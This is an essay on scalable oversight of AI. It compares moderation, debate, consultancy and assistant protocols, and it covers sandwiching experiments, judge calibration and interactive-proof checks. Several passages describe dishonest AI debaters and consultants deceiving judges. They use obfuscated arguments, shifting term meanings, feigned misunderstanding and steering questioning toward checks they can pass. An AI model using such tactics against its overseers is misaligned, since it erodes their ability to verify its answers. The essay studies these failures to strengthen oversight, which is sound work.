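# Can non-experts oversee expert AI? Moderation, debate and assistance compared

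## The problem: judging answers from systems that know more than you

Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising AI systems that know more, or reason better, than the people supervising them. "Scalable" means that the method should keep working as the systems improve. A non-expert overseer must accept or reject answers they could not have produced or fully checked. In many experiments, a weaker AI stands in for the person. Researchers have proposed that the overseer steer a discussion among several AIs, judge a debate between two of them, or work with one as an assistant. They disagree about which of these methods helps, and some doubt that any will work once the AI is far more capable than the overseer.

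Suppose a pilot in a science-fiction story of about 5,000 words refuses to land at a colony. Someone who has not read the story has to decide whether he refuses because he has learned that the colonists are infected or because he means to keep the cargo. Two AIs have read the story and can quote from it. One quotes a line in which the pilot asks about a fever, and the other quotes a line in which he counts the crates. Both quotations are genuine, and the person still has to choose between the two explanations.

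The plot is made up, but Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) put people in this position in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, mostly with skilled human debaters playing the AIs. In 91% of the debates, the judge began with little idea of the answer, giving an opening estimate between 45% and 55%.

### Why approval stops working

Developers train most chatbots partly on human approval. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people score or rank a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict those scores, and training pushes the first model towards outputs that the second one rates highly. The raters are the only check on truth in this process. Michael and colleagues point out that if raters cannot tell true outputs from false ones, training will produce a model that merely sounds truthful. A model rewarded for convincing the reader about the pilot gets the same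 reward for a well-told story about greed as for one about infection.

*A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) distinguishes overseeing a model in training from overseeing it in use, where the aim is to catch false outputs and harmful actions. Approval fails in use for the same reason it fails in training. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) describes a user who receives an argument they could not have written and cannot tell from reading it whether to accept its conclusion. Asking the model to explain itself helps little, because an explanation can be plausible without reflecting how the model reached its answer.

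A check with a known chance of exposing an error would help, on their account. Suppose an AI claims that a conference schedule meets 100 requirements, and the organiser tests one at random. If exactly one requirement fails, the test finds it with probability 1/100, and fifty independent draws still miss it about 60% of the time. A single failed check proves the schedule wrong, but passed checks only make it more likely to be right, so noticing an error and verifying an answer are different tasks that take different amounts of work. The schedule is an easy case because these odds can be calculated, whereas nobody knows the chance that a follow-up question about the pilot will expose a misleading quotation.

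### Missing information and missing skill

A judge who hasn't read the story lacks information, and with the text and half an hour they would need no AI. Someone judging a proof in a branch of mathematics they never studied already has the proof but lacks the skill to evaluate it.

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested gaps in information and gaps in skill separately. In some tasks, the stronger models saw an article that the judge model did not. In others, on subjects such as mathematics, logic and graduate-level science, all the models saw the same question, but the judge was a weaker model. On the article tasks, every judge did best when the researchers gave it the article, but a skill gap can't be closed that way. Debate generally beat the judge's unaided answers when the article was hidden, and helped little or not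 at all on the tasks without one.

Experiments hide texts from the judge mostly because it is practical. The judge has no prior knowledge of a little-known story, the answer key already exists, and almost anyone can serve as the non-expert. A skill gap takes far more work to set up. *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness* (Bowman, 2023), a talk on human-moderated debate, describes a set of questions that people with PhD-level training in biology, physics or chemistry wrote for this purpose. Others in the same subfield can answer them, but specialists from another field do poorly even after searching the web for half an hour or more.

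Bowman also pointed out that if a hidden-story debate runs long enough, the quotations add up to the whole story, and the judge can read that and ignore the arguments. Michael and colleagues guarded against this by penalizing judges for each extra round, and their debates revealed only 3.5% of the story on average. They still concede that they tested "a limited notion of expertise gap". The long-run worry is about systems that reason better than their overseers, and results about hidden stories apply to those systems only by analogy.

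### Sandwiching

An experiment can score the overseer only if someone knows the right answer, but the situation that matters most is one where nobody does. In 2021, Ajeya Cotra proposed a way round this problem, called sandwiching. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) turned it into an experimental programme.

The researchers choose a task that a model does better than non-experts but worse than experts. The experts can do the task and judge the model's work, while the non-experts understand the task but lack some knowledge or skill it needs. The non-experts try to get reliable performance out of the model by questioning it, prompting it or training it further, without any help from experts, including anything experts have written. They stop when they are convinced they have succeeded. After that, the experts compare the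 result with what they could have obtained from the same model themselves. If the non-experts were wrong, the researchers revise the method and start again. The aim is a method that works the first time, so that experts no longer need to check the result.

Medical advice is the usual example. A language model has been trained on more medical research than any clinician has read, but also on much debunked research and uninformed discussion. Can people with no medical training get only the sound advice from it, without consulting a doctor or a textbook?

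Actual experiments have been looser than this. Bowman and colleagues let participants talk to a fixed model but not retrain it, and used answer keys instead of experts. They also showed participants the correct answer after each question, which they acknowledge removes one of the hardest parts of the problem, knowing when a method is good enough to trust. Under these conditions, people chatting with an unreliable assistant did better than either the people or the assistant alone.

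The hope is to extrapolate from these experiments. As the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* puts it, if a protocol lifts non-experts to expert level, that is evidence that it would lift experts to reliable answers beyond their own level. It is some evidence, but every question in a sandwiching experiment has an answer that human experts can recognise, so people can follow the supporting argument. Bowman's talk describes a case that these experiments leave out, where the right answer has no supporting argument simple enough for a person to follow. Experimenters also get their dishonest AI by instructing a model to argue for a falsehood, and Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues note that such results assume current models can imitate misaligned behaviour "reasonably well". A system with its own reasons to deceive might do it differently.

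Sandwiching is therefore better at ruling out methods than at showing that they work. If a protocol cannot bring laypeople near expert level on questions with known answers, we have no reason to rely on it where the answers are unknown. Even failures need careful interpretation, since a protocol may fail only because the models were too weak to play their roles.

### Four arrangements, one question

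The pilot's refusal to land can go through each of the main protocols.

In **moderation**, the human directs a discussion among AIs by asking questions, demanding evidence, assigning checks and deciding when to stop. The reader might ask one AI for every passage in which the pilot mentions the colony, and ask another to look for passages the first missed.

In **debate**, two AIs argue for opposing answers, and each is rewarded for convincing a judge. One argues for infection and the other for greed, and each has an incentive to point out anything the other has misrepresented or left out.

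In **consultancy**, a single AI argues for an assigned answer, right or wrong, while the judge questions it. If the assigned answer is greed, the AI will tell the reader about the crates, and the reader must think to ask about illness. Researchers use consultancy mainly as a comparison for debate, though Zhang and colleagues observe that anyone deciding whether to accept one chatbot's answer is in much the same position as the judge.

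In **assistant-based oversight**, the human decides with help from an AI that answers questions, criticises or fact-checks, and is not assigned a side to argue. The reader asks the assistant what the pilot says just before he refuses, requests the exact quotation, and then asks the assistant to look for flaws in the reader's tentative answer.

These arrangements can be combined. Bowman's 2023 proposal sets two AIs against each other, as in debate, but lets the judge join them in an unstructured conversation and requires evidence the judge can check, such as a scientific paper or a piece of code to run. In Bowman's slides, the judge may also decline to decide if neither side makes a compelling case. When a combined protocol does well, researchers need a further comparison to learn whether the opposition between the AIs or the judge's steering was responsible.

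### Measuring success

Accuracy, the share of questions the overseer answers correctly, means little by itself, since random guessing scores 50% on two-choice questions. It is more useful to compare it with the direct baseline, the judge's accuracy without any protocol. Kenton and colleagues measured this baseline with the article hidden and, where an article existed, again with the article in view. A protocol should beat the first figure, and if it matched the second, the judge would have lost no accuracy by not reading the article. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues object that the first figure is too easy a target, because the unaided judge has seen less than a judge who has read the debaters' quotations. Some of any improvement comes just from having that extra information.

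Then there is calibration, the match between a judge's stated confidence and how often the judge is right. Of the answers that a well-calibrated judge gives at 80% confidence, about 80% are correct. To measure it, Michael and colleagues sorted judgments into bands ten percentage points wide and averaged the gaps between confidence and accuracy. They also scored judges in a way that rewards candour:

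score = log₂(*p*) − 0.05*t*

Here *p* is the final probability the judge gives to the correct answer, and *t* is the number of times the judge chose to continue. Before the length penalty, a judge who stays at 50% scores −1, one who puts 99% on the correct answer scores almost zero, and one who puts 99% on the wrong answer scores about −6.6. Judges get the best expected score by reporting what they actually believe. Even so, when these judges were at least 95% confident at the end of a debate between humans, they were right only 88% of the time.

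Confident errors of this kind matter more than raw accuracy shows. Suppose one overseer answers 100 questions and gets 85 right, while another answers 70, gets 69 right and declines the rest. If coin flips settle the declined questions, the second overseer's expected accuracy is 84%, almost the same as the first's. But the first has endorsed 15 wrong answers and the second only one. Bowman prefers the second kind of overseer, and would accept many unresolved debates as long as the resolved ones come out right. Zhang and colleagues build the same preference into their protocol, which rejects a claim by default when the budget for checking runs out. This caution can also cause true claims to be rejected, because each additional check is another chance for someone to make a mistake.

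### When the AI picks its own side

Consultancy experiments usually assign the AI the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always agrees with it scores 50%, no better than guessing. In what Kenton and colleagues call open consultancy, the AI argues for the answer it thinks correct, so a judge who always agrees is right as often as the AI is. Their AI chose correctly on 88% of the questions with a source article, 84% of the text questions without one and 71% of those involving images.

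Let *q* be the share of questions on which the AI is right, *a* the judge's chance of accepting a correct answer, and *b* the judge's chance of rejecting a wrong one. The judge's accuracy is *qa* + (1 − *q*)*b*. Accepting every answer gives an accuracy of *q*, so the judge does better than that only if (1 − *q*)*b* is greater than *q*(1 − *a*). Suppose a judge accepts 90% of correct answers and rejects 30% of wrong ones. With assigned sides, where the AI is right half the time, this judge scores 60%, which is better than chance. With an AI that picks its own side and is right 75% of the time, the same judge scores 75%, no better than accepting every answer. If the AI is right 88% of the time, a judge who wrongly rejects one correct answer in ten has to catch 73% of the errors to match the score from accepting everything. If the AI is right 95% of the time, that judge falls short of that score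 even by catching every error.

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) observed this problem in *Confirmation Bias*. They gave 106 people questions on law, surgery and translation into the constructed language Lojban, along with GPT-4 answers that were right 75% of the time. After about 20 minutes of online research per question, participants averaged 73% or 74% accuracy, depending on whether they also had AI-written research tips. Their confidence in the AI's answer rose after the research even when the answer was wrong.

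Blind trust is not good oversight, however. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary protocol, OpenTrust, in which the AI chooses an answer and the judge always believes it. It would score very well with today's mostly truthful models, even though the judge supervises nothing. The researchers propose measuring how much better an AI does by arguing for the truth than for a falsehood. If the judge gives the AI's answer a probability of 0.8 when it is true and 0.6 when it is false, the measure is the difference between the natural logarithms of those probabilities, about 0.29. Under OpenTrust both probabilities are 1, so the difference is zero.

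Michael and colleagues chose the even split as a worst-case version of RLHF, in which the expert is as likely to mislead as to inform. It tests whether a judge can resist a dishonest expert, but gives little evidence about whether a protocol improves on simply believing a system that is usually right. Testing that requires a comparison with an AI that chooses which answer to defend, with the judge's accuracy reported separately for the questions where the AI chose wrongly. When Kenton and colleagues reported their results this way, judges facing a lone consultant did well where it had chosen correctly and badly where it had not.

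## The case for steering the discussion

A consultant arguing that the pilot is greedy will never mention the line about the fever, so a judge who only reads what the AI offers won't see it. The case for moderation starts with the judge's ability to ask questions. Someone who cannot evaluate a whole argument can still decide which part of it to examine, who must answer, and what will count as an answer.

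Courts rely on non-experts to steer discussions between experts. A judge who knows no chemistry can make a forensic chemist define a term, produce the laboratory record and face a second chemist. An audience member suggested that peer review is a better model for overseeing AI because scientists argue for what they believe. Bowman replied that nobody can assume this of a language model. A criminal trial is the closer comparison because everyone's motives are suspect there.

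An AI defending a true account of the story can answer any question honestly because the account fits every line, but a false account has to go wrong somewhere, perhaps in a misquoted line or in a word that changes its meaning halfway through. A moderator can find the error by asking questions without knowing where it is, given a reasonable chance of hitting it and the ability to keep trying. Zhang and colleagues add, from psychology, that people tend to evaluate other people's arguments better than they scrutinise their own, which favours having the AI argue and the human ask questions.

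"Moderation" has no settled technical meaning. A commenter on *The AI Debate Debate*, a forum post, uses "moderator" for the judge of a debate. *Meta-Moderator* (Hu, Wan and colleagues, 2026) uses it for a language model that decides when other models should stop debating. In *The Kitchen Loop* (2026), which describes a system for automated software development, the moderator is an AI that arranges turns and writes up the result but never offers an opinion. The work closest to moderation as a method of human oversight is "human-moderated AI-AI debate", a 2023 research agenda by Sam Bowman and Tamera Lanham.

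### Bowman and Lanham's proposal

The agenda grew out of work at Anthropic and New York University. *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*, which reports experiments that Ansh Radhakrishnan led at Anthropic, quotes the agenda's main features. The two debaters are usually copies of one model, and training rewards each according to the judge's final confidence. If the judge ends up 75% confident in answer A, the debater for A gets a small reward and the debater for B gets a small penalty.

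Many debate designs fix who speaks when, and on which point. Bowman and Lanham leave the conversation free and expect good habits to develop through training, as debaters learn what convinces the judge and the judge learns which habits lead to correct verdicts. For example, a judge might learn to distrust a debater who answers a question with another question.

If debaters didn't have to back every factual claim with checkable evidence, free conversation would reward making things up. Radhakrishnan's team automated part of the checking for debates about stories hidden from the judge. A program marked each quotation as verified if it matched the story and unverified if it didn't, even when the mismatch was an innocent slip. The researchers told the judge model to trust only verified quotations. This check catches invented quotations, but not genuine ones that a debater uses misleadingly.

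The judge also needs training. Judges practice on questions with known answers and find out after each debate whether they were right. Bowman hopes that someone who falls for a fallacy, loses, and hears why will eventually stop falling for it, but concedes that "none of this works" if some human blind spots remain after any amount of correction.

Modest evidence suggests that feedback helps, at least for an AI judge. In Radhakrishnan's experiments, training raised a judge model's accuracy on unseen questions from 73.1% to 77.7%. A model trained on the same questions without seeing the debates stayed at about 67%, so the judge had learned something about weighing arguments. But each debater wrote one long argument and the judge could not ask questions, so the experiment did not test whether steering the discussion helps.

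The proposal's most demanding rule is that the judge should stay at 50–50 until fully satisfied that one answer is right. Even if one debater has been clearer and more cooperative and has dealt with every objection, the judge should not move if that debater's own case has gaps. Bowman expects a winning case to be "pretty close to a proof". Such debates could be very long, and many would never reach a verdict.

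Bowman accepts this drawback because of the method's purpose. If doctors face a new disease and ask a model which molecules to test as drugs, a tentative answer of unknown reliability is no use to them. Bowman pictures debate as a last resort for a small, heavily trained group of judges, not as a product for the general public. The judges might use it, for example, to check whether a less demanding method of getting truthful answers works. If they wrongly approve that method, the mistake affects everyone who relies on it, whereas an undecided debate leaves the method unapproved.

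The rule is also a defence against obfuscated arguments, which are false arguments so tangled that neither side can locate the flaw. A judge who must pick a winner will sometimes pick the debater who made such an argument, but a judge who can decline has a safer option. The rule can therefore prevent some wrong verdicts, though the debater with the wrong answer still has a reason to confuse matters, since a draw is better than a loss. It also depends on judges recognising when they have good reason to be satisfied, and even after months of practice, human judges in the hidden-story debates confidently chose the wrong answer 6% or 7% of the time.

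### What a moderator can ask

Bowman and Lanham leave the choice of questions to the judge. Some useful questions come from experiments at OpenAI in late 2019, which Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe in *Writeup*. People debated short but confusing physics problems in front of judges who didn't know the subject. The debaters did most of the questioning, but a moderator could ask the same questions.

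Asking for a definition can expose an argument that seems sound only because a word is vague. There are four prime numbers up to 10, but in one of the team's examples a debater claims there are five and says that two of them lie "between 5 and 10". If "between" includes 5, then 5 and 7 qualify, but the debater has already counted 5 among the smaller primes. If it excludes 5, only 7 qualifies. The error is hard to see until someone asks what "between" means, and either answer shows where to look for it.

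Experts' terms are harder to hold to one meaning. Another debater argued that when air escapes from an iceberg floating in a tub, the iceberg sinks lower, "its displacement increases", and the tub overflows. The displacement of the remaining ice does increase, but the total displacement of the ice and trapped air does not, and the tub would overflow only if the total increased. If challenged on either step, the debater could switch to the meaning of "displacement" that made that step true.

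Asking a debater the same question twice can expose an argument that relies on an ambiguous term. Barnes and colleagues let a debater question a copy of the opponent, taken from the moment the opponent made the statement. The copy has no information about which step has since been attacked, so it cannot choose the meaning that would defend that step. Either it keeps to one meaning, which makes one of the steps false, or different copies contradict one another. In the idealised theory, allowing this questioning greatly enlarges the class of problems that debate can settle, from those solvable with limited memory (PSPACE) to those whose solutions may take exponentially long to check (NEXP).

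People can only imitate this rule, but anyone using an AI can open a second conversation. The method in *IUQ* (2026) splits a long answer into single claims, asks the model about each one outside the original context, and treats contradictions as a sign that the model made the claim up. Consistency is weaker evidence than contradiction, because a model that has learned a falsehood will repeat it.

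Isolating the point of disagreement helps when an argument is too long for the judge to assess. In the 2019 rules, each debater lists objections to the other's argument and concedes or contests those it receives. The next round deals with a single contested objection, and the process repeats until the judge has one narrow question left, which decides the whole debate. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) have the AIs look for the point of disagreement together instead of competing, as parties do with a mediator. Both methods make a false statement easier to spot because fewer true statements surround it.

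But a small piece of a large argument is often ambiguous out of context, and a verdict that rests on one point fails if someone picked the wrong point. Bowman and Lanham therefore have the judge consider the entire argument. They accept that some questions will then take enormous resources to settle and that others may be impossible.

A moderator can also ask each side what to look up. The reader of the pilot's story might ask both AIs, "Which passage would show that you are wrong?" An honest AI arguing for greed could point to the conversation about the fever. If only one side can name a test, the moderator learns something even before anyone runs it. Even an AI that argues well for a falsehood can't alter the medical journal or train timetable that the moderator consults. But it can recommend a poor source, and finding a claim in a source doesn't show that the source is right.

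Bringing in a fresh AI can reveal that the first two agreed only because they shared a context or a mistake. *The Kitchen Loop* draws its debaters from three model families, on the grounds that three copies of one model "rapidly converge to groupthink". When the same model serves as moderator and debater, the system also hides the moderator's notes from the debater. These are design decisions, not experimental results. Models from different companies may share errors because they learned from similar text, so a newcomer's agreement is weaker evidence than a fully independent opinion would be. If the newcomer disagrees, the moderator has something new to ask about.

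Finally, the moderator has to decide when to stop. Hu and colleagues describe debates that repeat themselves, drift off topic, or reach the right answer only for the final vote to reject it. They trained a language model to read each round and either call for another or stop and give an answer. They rewarded it for stopping once a debater had proposed the correct answer, and for choosing that answer. On one set of general-knowledge questions, with debaters built on the small model Llama 3.1 8B, the trained moderator scored 67.2%, against 61.6% for an untrained one and 64.0% for a rule based on the debaters' agreement. With a different small model, training made no difference on those questions but more than doubled the score on a mathematics test, from 13.8% to 29.4%. The results show that models can learn when to stop a debate, but these moderators were about as capable as the debaters,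 so we can't conclude that a non-expert could learn this too.

### How much questioning is enough?

The chance that any of these moves will expose a falsehood is unknown, so a moderator can make all of them and still not know how likely the answer is to be right. Zhang and colleagues worked out what a moderator would need to estimate that likelihood. They drew on interactive proofs, a branch of computer science in which a powerful "prover" makes a claim and a much weaker "verifier" questions it before deciding whether to accept it. They replaced the error-free program that serves as verifier in the classical theory with a person who makes mistakes, questioning an AI with unlimited computing power.

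The claim stays the same in every round. The person chooses something to check, the AI supplies the details, and the person carries out the check. The claim is rejected if any check fails or if the rounds run out before there is enough evidence to accept it.

Two numbers describe a round. The first, *q*, is an upper limit on the chance that a false claim passes a check that the person carries out correctly. The second, *c*, is a lower limit on the chance that the person does carry it out correctly. A false claim is certain to fail only if the check exposes it and the person makes no mistake, so its chance of passing is at most

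*r* = 1 − *c*(1 − *q*)

The person starts a running score at 1 and divides it by *r* after every pass. They accept the claim when the score reaches 1/δ, where δ is the risk they are willing to take of accepting a false claim. If δ is 5%, the score has to reach 20.

Zhang and colleagues prove that the chance of ever accepting a false claim is then at most δ, whatever strategy the AI uses. When the claim is false, each round multiplies the score by 1/*r* with probability at most *r* and otherwise reduces it to zero, so the score doesn't grow on average. A score that starts at 1, never goes negative and doesn't grow on average has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20.

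A second theorem, for true claims, also uses the chance that an honest AI gives an adequate answer. The probability of accepting a true claim is at least the product, over all the rounds needed, of that chance and *c*.

Matrix multiplication is an example where *q* has a known minimum. Suppose an AI says that multiplying two large tables of numbers, A and B, gives C. Redoing the work would take a person hours. They can instead draw a random list of zeros and ones, multiply it by B and then by A, multiply the same list by C, and compare the two results. If C is wrong, the results differ at least half the time, so *q* is at least 0.5. The computer scientist Rusins Freivalds published this fact in 1977.

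If the person gets 5% of checks wrong, *c* is 0.95 and *r* is 0.525. The extra 0.025 is the chance that the check would have exposed the error but the person makes a mistake. Four passes bring the score to about 13 and a fifth brings it to about 25, so a 5% target takes five checks. A false claim gets through five independent rounds at most 0.525⁵, or about 4%, of the time. Adding the two risks gives a rougher estimate of 0.55 per round, or about 5% over five rounds.

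A true claim must survive the same five rounds. If the AI always answers properly but any botched check leads the person to reject the claim, the person wrongly rejects it about 23% of the time (1 − 0.95⁵). Ten rounds would cut the risk of accepting a falsehood to about 0.2% but raise the risk of rejecting a truth to 40%. These are worst cases, since they assume that a botched check always helps a false claim and always causes a true one to be rejected.

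Making each check easier improves both figures. In an example with assumed rates of human error, Zhang and colleagues compare five of these random checks with one complete multiplication. The person gets each small check right about 99% of the time and the complete one about 94% of the time. Five small checks accept a wrong product at most 3.3% of the time, while the complete check may accept one 6.2% of the time, even though it is more thorough in principle. The advantage depends on how tiring the full multiplication is. When they halve its assumed mental load, the complete check also meets the 5% target. They have not yet tested any of this on people.

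### When errors repeat

Unlike the multiplication above, the theorems do not assume that rounds are independent. They do require the limits *q* and *c* to hold in every round, not just on average, whatever has happened in the conversation so far, which is just as demanding.

Suppose the average chance of a false claim passing a check is still 0.525, but one false claim in five concerns something this judge never notices. Those claims pass every check, and the others pass each check about 41% of the time. Five rounds now let through 21% of false claims instead of 4%, and further rounds can't bring that below 20%. About 96% of the false claims that survive five rounds are ones this judge will never catch, so passing a sixth check is almost no evidence that a claim is true.

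Mistakes have a different effect when they are clustered. Suppose the 5% of botched checks all come from one checker in twenty, who botches every check. The chance of rejecting a true claim falls from 23% to 5%, because the other nineteen never make a mistake. But the chance of accepting a false claim doubles to about 8%, because in the worst case the twentieth checker passes everything.

An AI can also create dependence deliberately, by leading the conversation towards questions it can answer. Freivalds' check resists this because the person draws a new random list each time, so the AI cannot prepare for it. For ordinary conversations, Zhang and colleagues suggest that in every round there should be a fixed chance that the person picks a check at random from a complete list. Otherwise, the person can follow up whatever looks suspicious. The AI can't tell which kind of question it is answering.

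Reaching the guarantee takes far longer than checking every requirement once. Take the conference schedule with 100 requirements, a person who checks correctly 90% of the time, and a 5% target. If one round in five uses a random check, the claim must pass 1,663 rounds. If every round does, it must still pass 332, and a true claim would almost certainly be wrongly rejected in one of them.

### Not knowing what to ask

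All of this depends on the moderator asking good questions, and a person who doesn't understand the subject may not know what to ask. They may not notice that a word is ambiguous and needs defining, or that an answer is evasive and should be rejected.

The 2019 experiments strongly support this objection. Barnes and colleagues found that debates did not work reliably even when very smart, motivated judges spent about an hour questioning the debaters. Dishonest debaters pretended not to understand questions or answered them with other questions. Some framed the problem misleadingly and then made only true statements within that frame. In response, the team replaced free conversation with strict rules. Bowman and Lanham later returned to free conversation, hoping it would work with trained judges who can refuse to decide.

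Simulations with AI verifiers support the same conclusion. Zhang and colleagues report tests in which Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6. On graduate-level science questions, Haiku accepted 67% of Sonnet's correct first answers and 15% of the wrong ones. On Humanity's Last Exam, a much harder test, it accepted 25% of the correct answers and 32% of the wrong ones, so its approval did not indicate that an answer was correct. *Trust but Verify* (2026) attributes this failure to the verifier's lack of knowledge. A more capable verifier, Gemini 3.1 Pro, did better on the same questions with GPT-5.5 as the prover, accepting 74% of correct answers and 37% of wrong ones. This result fits the explanation but does not prove it, because the prover changed too.

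Random checking is the best reply to the objection. The conference organiser needs only a complete list of requirements and the ability to compare two times, and doesn't have to guess where a clash might be. Haiku had no such list and chose its own questions. The reply is sound whenever someone can break a claim into a complete set of simple checks, but nobody can do this for a claim about the pilot's motives.

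A moderator who has no list of questions can get them from the AIs. Each debater knows the subject and gains by exposing flaws in the other's case, so the moderator can ask each for the weakest point in its opponent's case and a way to test it. Bowman keeps the opposing debater partly for this reason. Judges facing a lone consultant had to think of many more questions themselves, and debates took only 68% as many words as consultations.

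This fails if both AIs miss the same thing. An audience member asked Bowman about a case where both are confidently wrong because neither has the right theory, and one wins with an argument that only looks right. Bowman answered that the judge must verify the sources and the logic instead of rewarding the better performance. A judge who can't finish checking them should stay at 50–50, so that the debate ends without a verdict rather than with a false one. That rule protects judges who realise they can't evaluate the argument, but not a judge who has checked every statement in a misleading argument, found each one true, and is satisfied.

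## The case for adversarial debate

A judge who has checked every statement in a misleading argument still doesn't know what was left out. In a debate, a rival AI that has read the same story can point out the omission, and it gains by quoting the line about the fever. The judge doesn't need to know the answer, or even what to ask, but must be able to recognise an error once a rival has pointed it out.

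### The game

In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed adversarial debate as a way to train AI systems. Two AIs each answer a question, then take turns making short statements, up to a limit. A human reads the exchange and picks a winner, and might be told to choose the debater that "said the most useful true thing". The game is zero-sum. Anything that raises one debater's chance of winning lowers the other's by the same amount, so neither gains by covering for its opponent.

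"AI safety via debate" gives the example of two AIs debating where someone should go on vacation. The first proposes Alaska, and the second proposes Bali, which sounds warmer. The first objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate ends when one side resigns because it has nothing left to say that would change the judge's mind. If the first AI had switched to Hawaii halfway through, it would have lost, because Bali was a good enough answer to Alaska.

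The debaters follow a single line of claim, objection and reply instead of listing everything relevant to the choice, and the judge treats the outcome as evidence about the arguments they didn't make. Irving and colleagues compare this to the board game Go. An amateur who can't evaluate a professional's moves can still count the score at the end of a game between two professionals and conclude that the winner is probably the better player.

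The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that is true, a capable opponent can win by exposing a lie, so training should push both debaters towards honesty. Developers could then use the opening answers without running the debate. Irving and colleagues think the claim has to be tested in each setting. In their only experiment, a toy case, two programs revealed six pixels of a handwritten digit to a judge program. The honest side won 89% of the time when the liar had to name its false digit at the start, and 74% when it didn't.

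### Ten splits

Debate's main attraction is that a judge can settle a long argument by checking only a small part of it. Suppose an AI claims that there are 173 prime numbers up to 1,024. There are 172, but a judge working alone would have to test 1,024 numbers to find that out. In a debate, the claimant must also state how many primes lie in each half of the range, and the judge checks that the two counts add up to 173. Since the total is wrong, at least one of the counts must be wrong too. The challenger points to a wrong half, the claimant divides it again, and so on. After ten splits a single number is left, and the claimant has to maintain that, say, 1,001 is prime. The judge finds that it is 7 × 11 × 13, after doing only ten additions and one test.

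Any argument of 1,024 steps works the same way if the debaters can arrange it as a binary tree, with the conclusion at the top and each part resting on two smaller parts. If the steps form a chain, the claimant states the intermediate result at the midpoint, and the challenger picks the half that contains a mistake. Doubling the length adds one split, so an argument of about a million steps takes twenty. A claimant whose total is correct can defend it by giving correct counts at every split, whichever half the challenger attacks.

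This method depends mostly on the challenger knowing where the error is. Suppose exactly one number is wrong and the challenger chooses halves by tossing a coin. It reaches the error with probability 1/2¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024, which is no better than the judge testing one number at random. Splitting makes an error easy to check once the challenger has located it, but doesn't help locate it. Obfuscated arguments are dangerous because they leave the honest debater in the same position, unable to tell which half to attack.

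### What a limited judge can settle

Irving and colleagues support the debate game with an analogy from complexity theory, the branch of computer science that classifies problems by the resources needed to solve them. They replace the human judge with an error-free program that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the question. The debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly.

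A non-expert judge working alone can solve only problems that are easy to solve directly. If an AI proposes a solution, the judge can also settle problems whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check, such as sudoku puzzles. If a second AI can reply, the judge can also settle some questions that no single piece of evidence can answer. For example, no one fact shows that Alaska is the best possible vacation destination, but the judge can conclude that it is if a perfect opponent can't name a better one.

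Further rounds let the debaters point out flaws in the objections, then flaws in the replies, and so on. If the number of rounds can grow with the size of the question, again no faster than a fixed power of it, the judge can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with similarly limited memory, however long they take. One such problem is whether the first player can force a win in a version of Go with a limit on the number of turns. The debaters play the game, and the judge checks that they follow the rules and counts the score.

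Irving and colleagues don't expect trained models to solve every problem in PSPACE. The theorem shows that a weak judge needn't be the limiting factor if the debaters are good enough. It doesn't show whether real debaters and real people come close to meeting those conditions.

### How many human judgements?

An honest debater might have to search through every possible argument to win, which is impractical without unlimited computing power. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2024) designed protocols in which the honest side needs little more effort than it would take to solve the problem, even against a liar with unlimited computing power. The protocols are "doubly efficient" because the judge also does little work.

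These debate protocols are meant for tasks like drafting a long contract. Misplaced commas have cost companies and governments millions of dollars, so every passage has to be right, and only human judgement can determine whether it is. In the simplest protocol, the claimant writes out all its reasoning, the challenger names one step as wrong, and a person rules on that step. The number of human judgements stays the same whether the reasoning has a hundred steps or a million.

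People disagree, so another protocol uses probabilities. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* gives the example of a review of research on whether caffeine helps college students learn. The claimant leaves out a study because of a methodological flaw, and predicts that three-quarters of people would agree that the study has this flaw. If the challenger objects, human raters look at the study, and the claimant wins if the share who agree is close enough to its prediction.

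This works well only if small shifts in the raters' opinions don't change the conclusion much. If their probabilities shift by one percentage point, the probability of the final answer may shift by at most *K* points, and the number of human answers required grows with *K*². That number doesn't depend on the length of the reasoning, but it can be enormous. In the proof, the judge settles one challenge by collecting 192 × (150*K*)² × ln 100 answers, which is about 20 million when *K* is 1. These constants were chosen to make the proof work, and nobody would run the protocol with them.

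The protocols also require that the debaters can predict human judgements very accurately, and that a person with enough time could check the reasoning in full. The second requirement rules out correct answers that have no supporting argument a person could follow.

*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) works out how much of a debate the judge has to read. It treats a calculation as a network of *s* simple logical operations, each with two inputs. The claimant writes down the result of every operation, and the challenger names one that is wrong. The judge reads the challenger's choice and that operation's claimed result and two inputs, a total of log₂(*s*) + 3 binary digits, or 13 for 1,024 operations.

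A judge can't do much better than this. Someone who reads *m* binary digits, choosing each based on the previous ones, can reach at most 2^*m* different positions across all possible inputs. If the answer can depend on any digit of a million-digit input, the judge must therefore read about 20. The researchers say overseeing a task of that size takes "around 20" digits, however complex it is, but this is the minimum. By their formula, a calculation with a trillion operations could take up to 43. Both figures are far below a million, but they count digits read by an error-free program in debates between AIs with unlimited computing power. The researchers list as open problems whether the result holds for limited debaters and whether real language models show the same pattern.

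### Arguments that one mistake can ruin

In all of these protocols, a single wrong step can invalidate the conclusion. In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) let the challenger object that an argument is this fragile. Suppose a claimant defends a statistical assumption on the grounds that most published papers on the subject are sound and support it, and says that two-thirds of them do. If it is false that most do, then at most half do, so the claimant has misdescribed at least a sixth of all the papers, or at least a quarter of those it listed as supportive. A challenger that picks one of the listed papers at random therefore has at least a one-in-four chance of catching a false claim, without knowing beforehand where it is.

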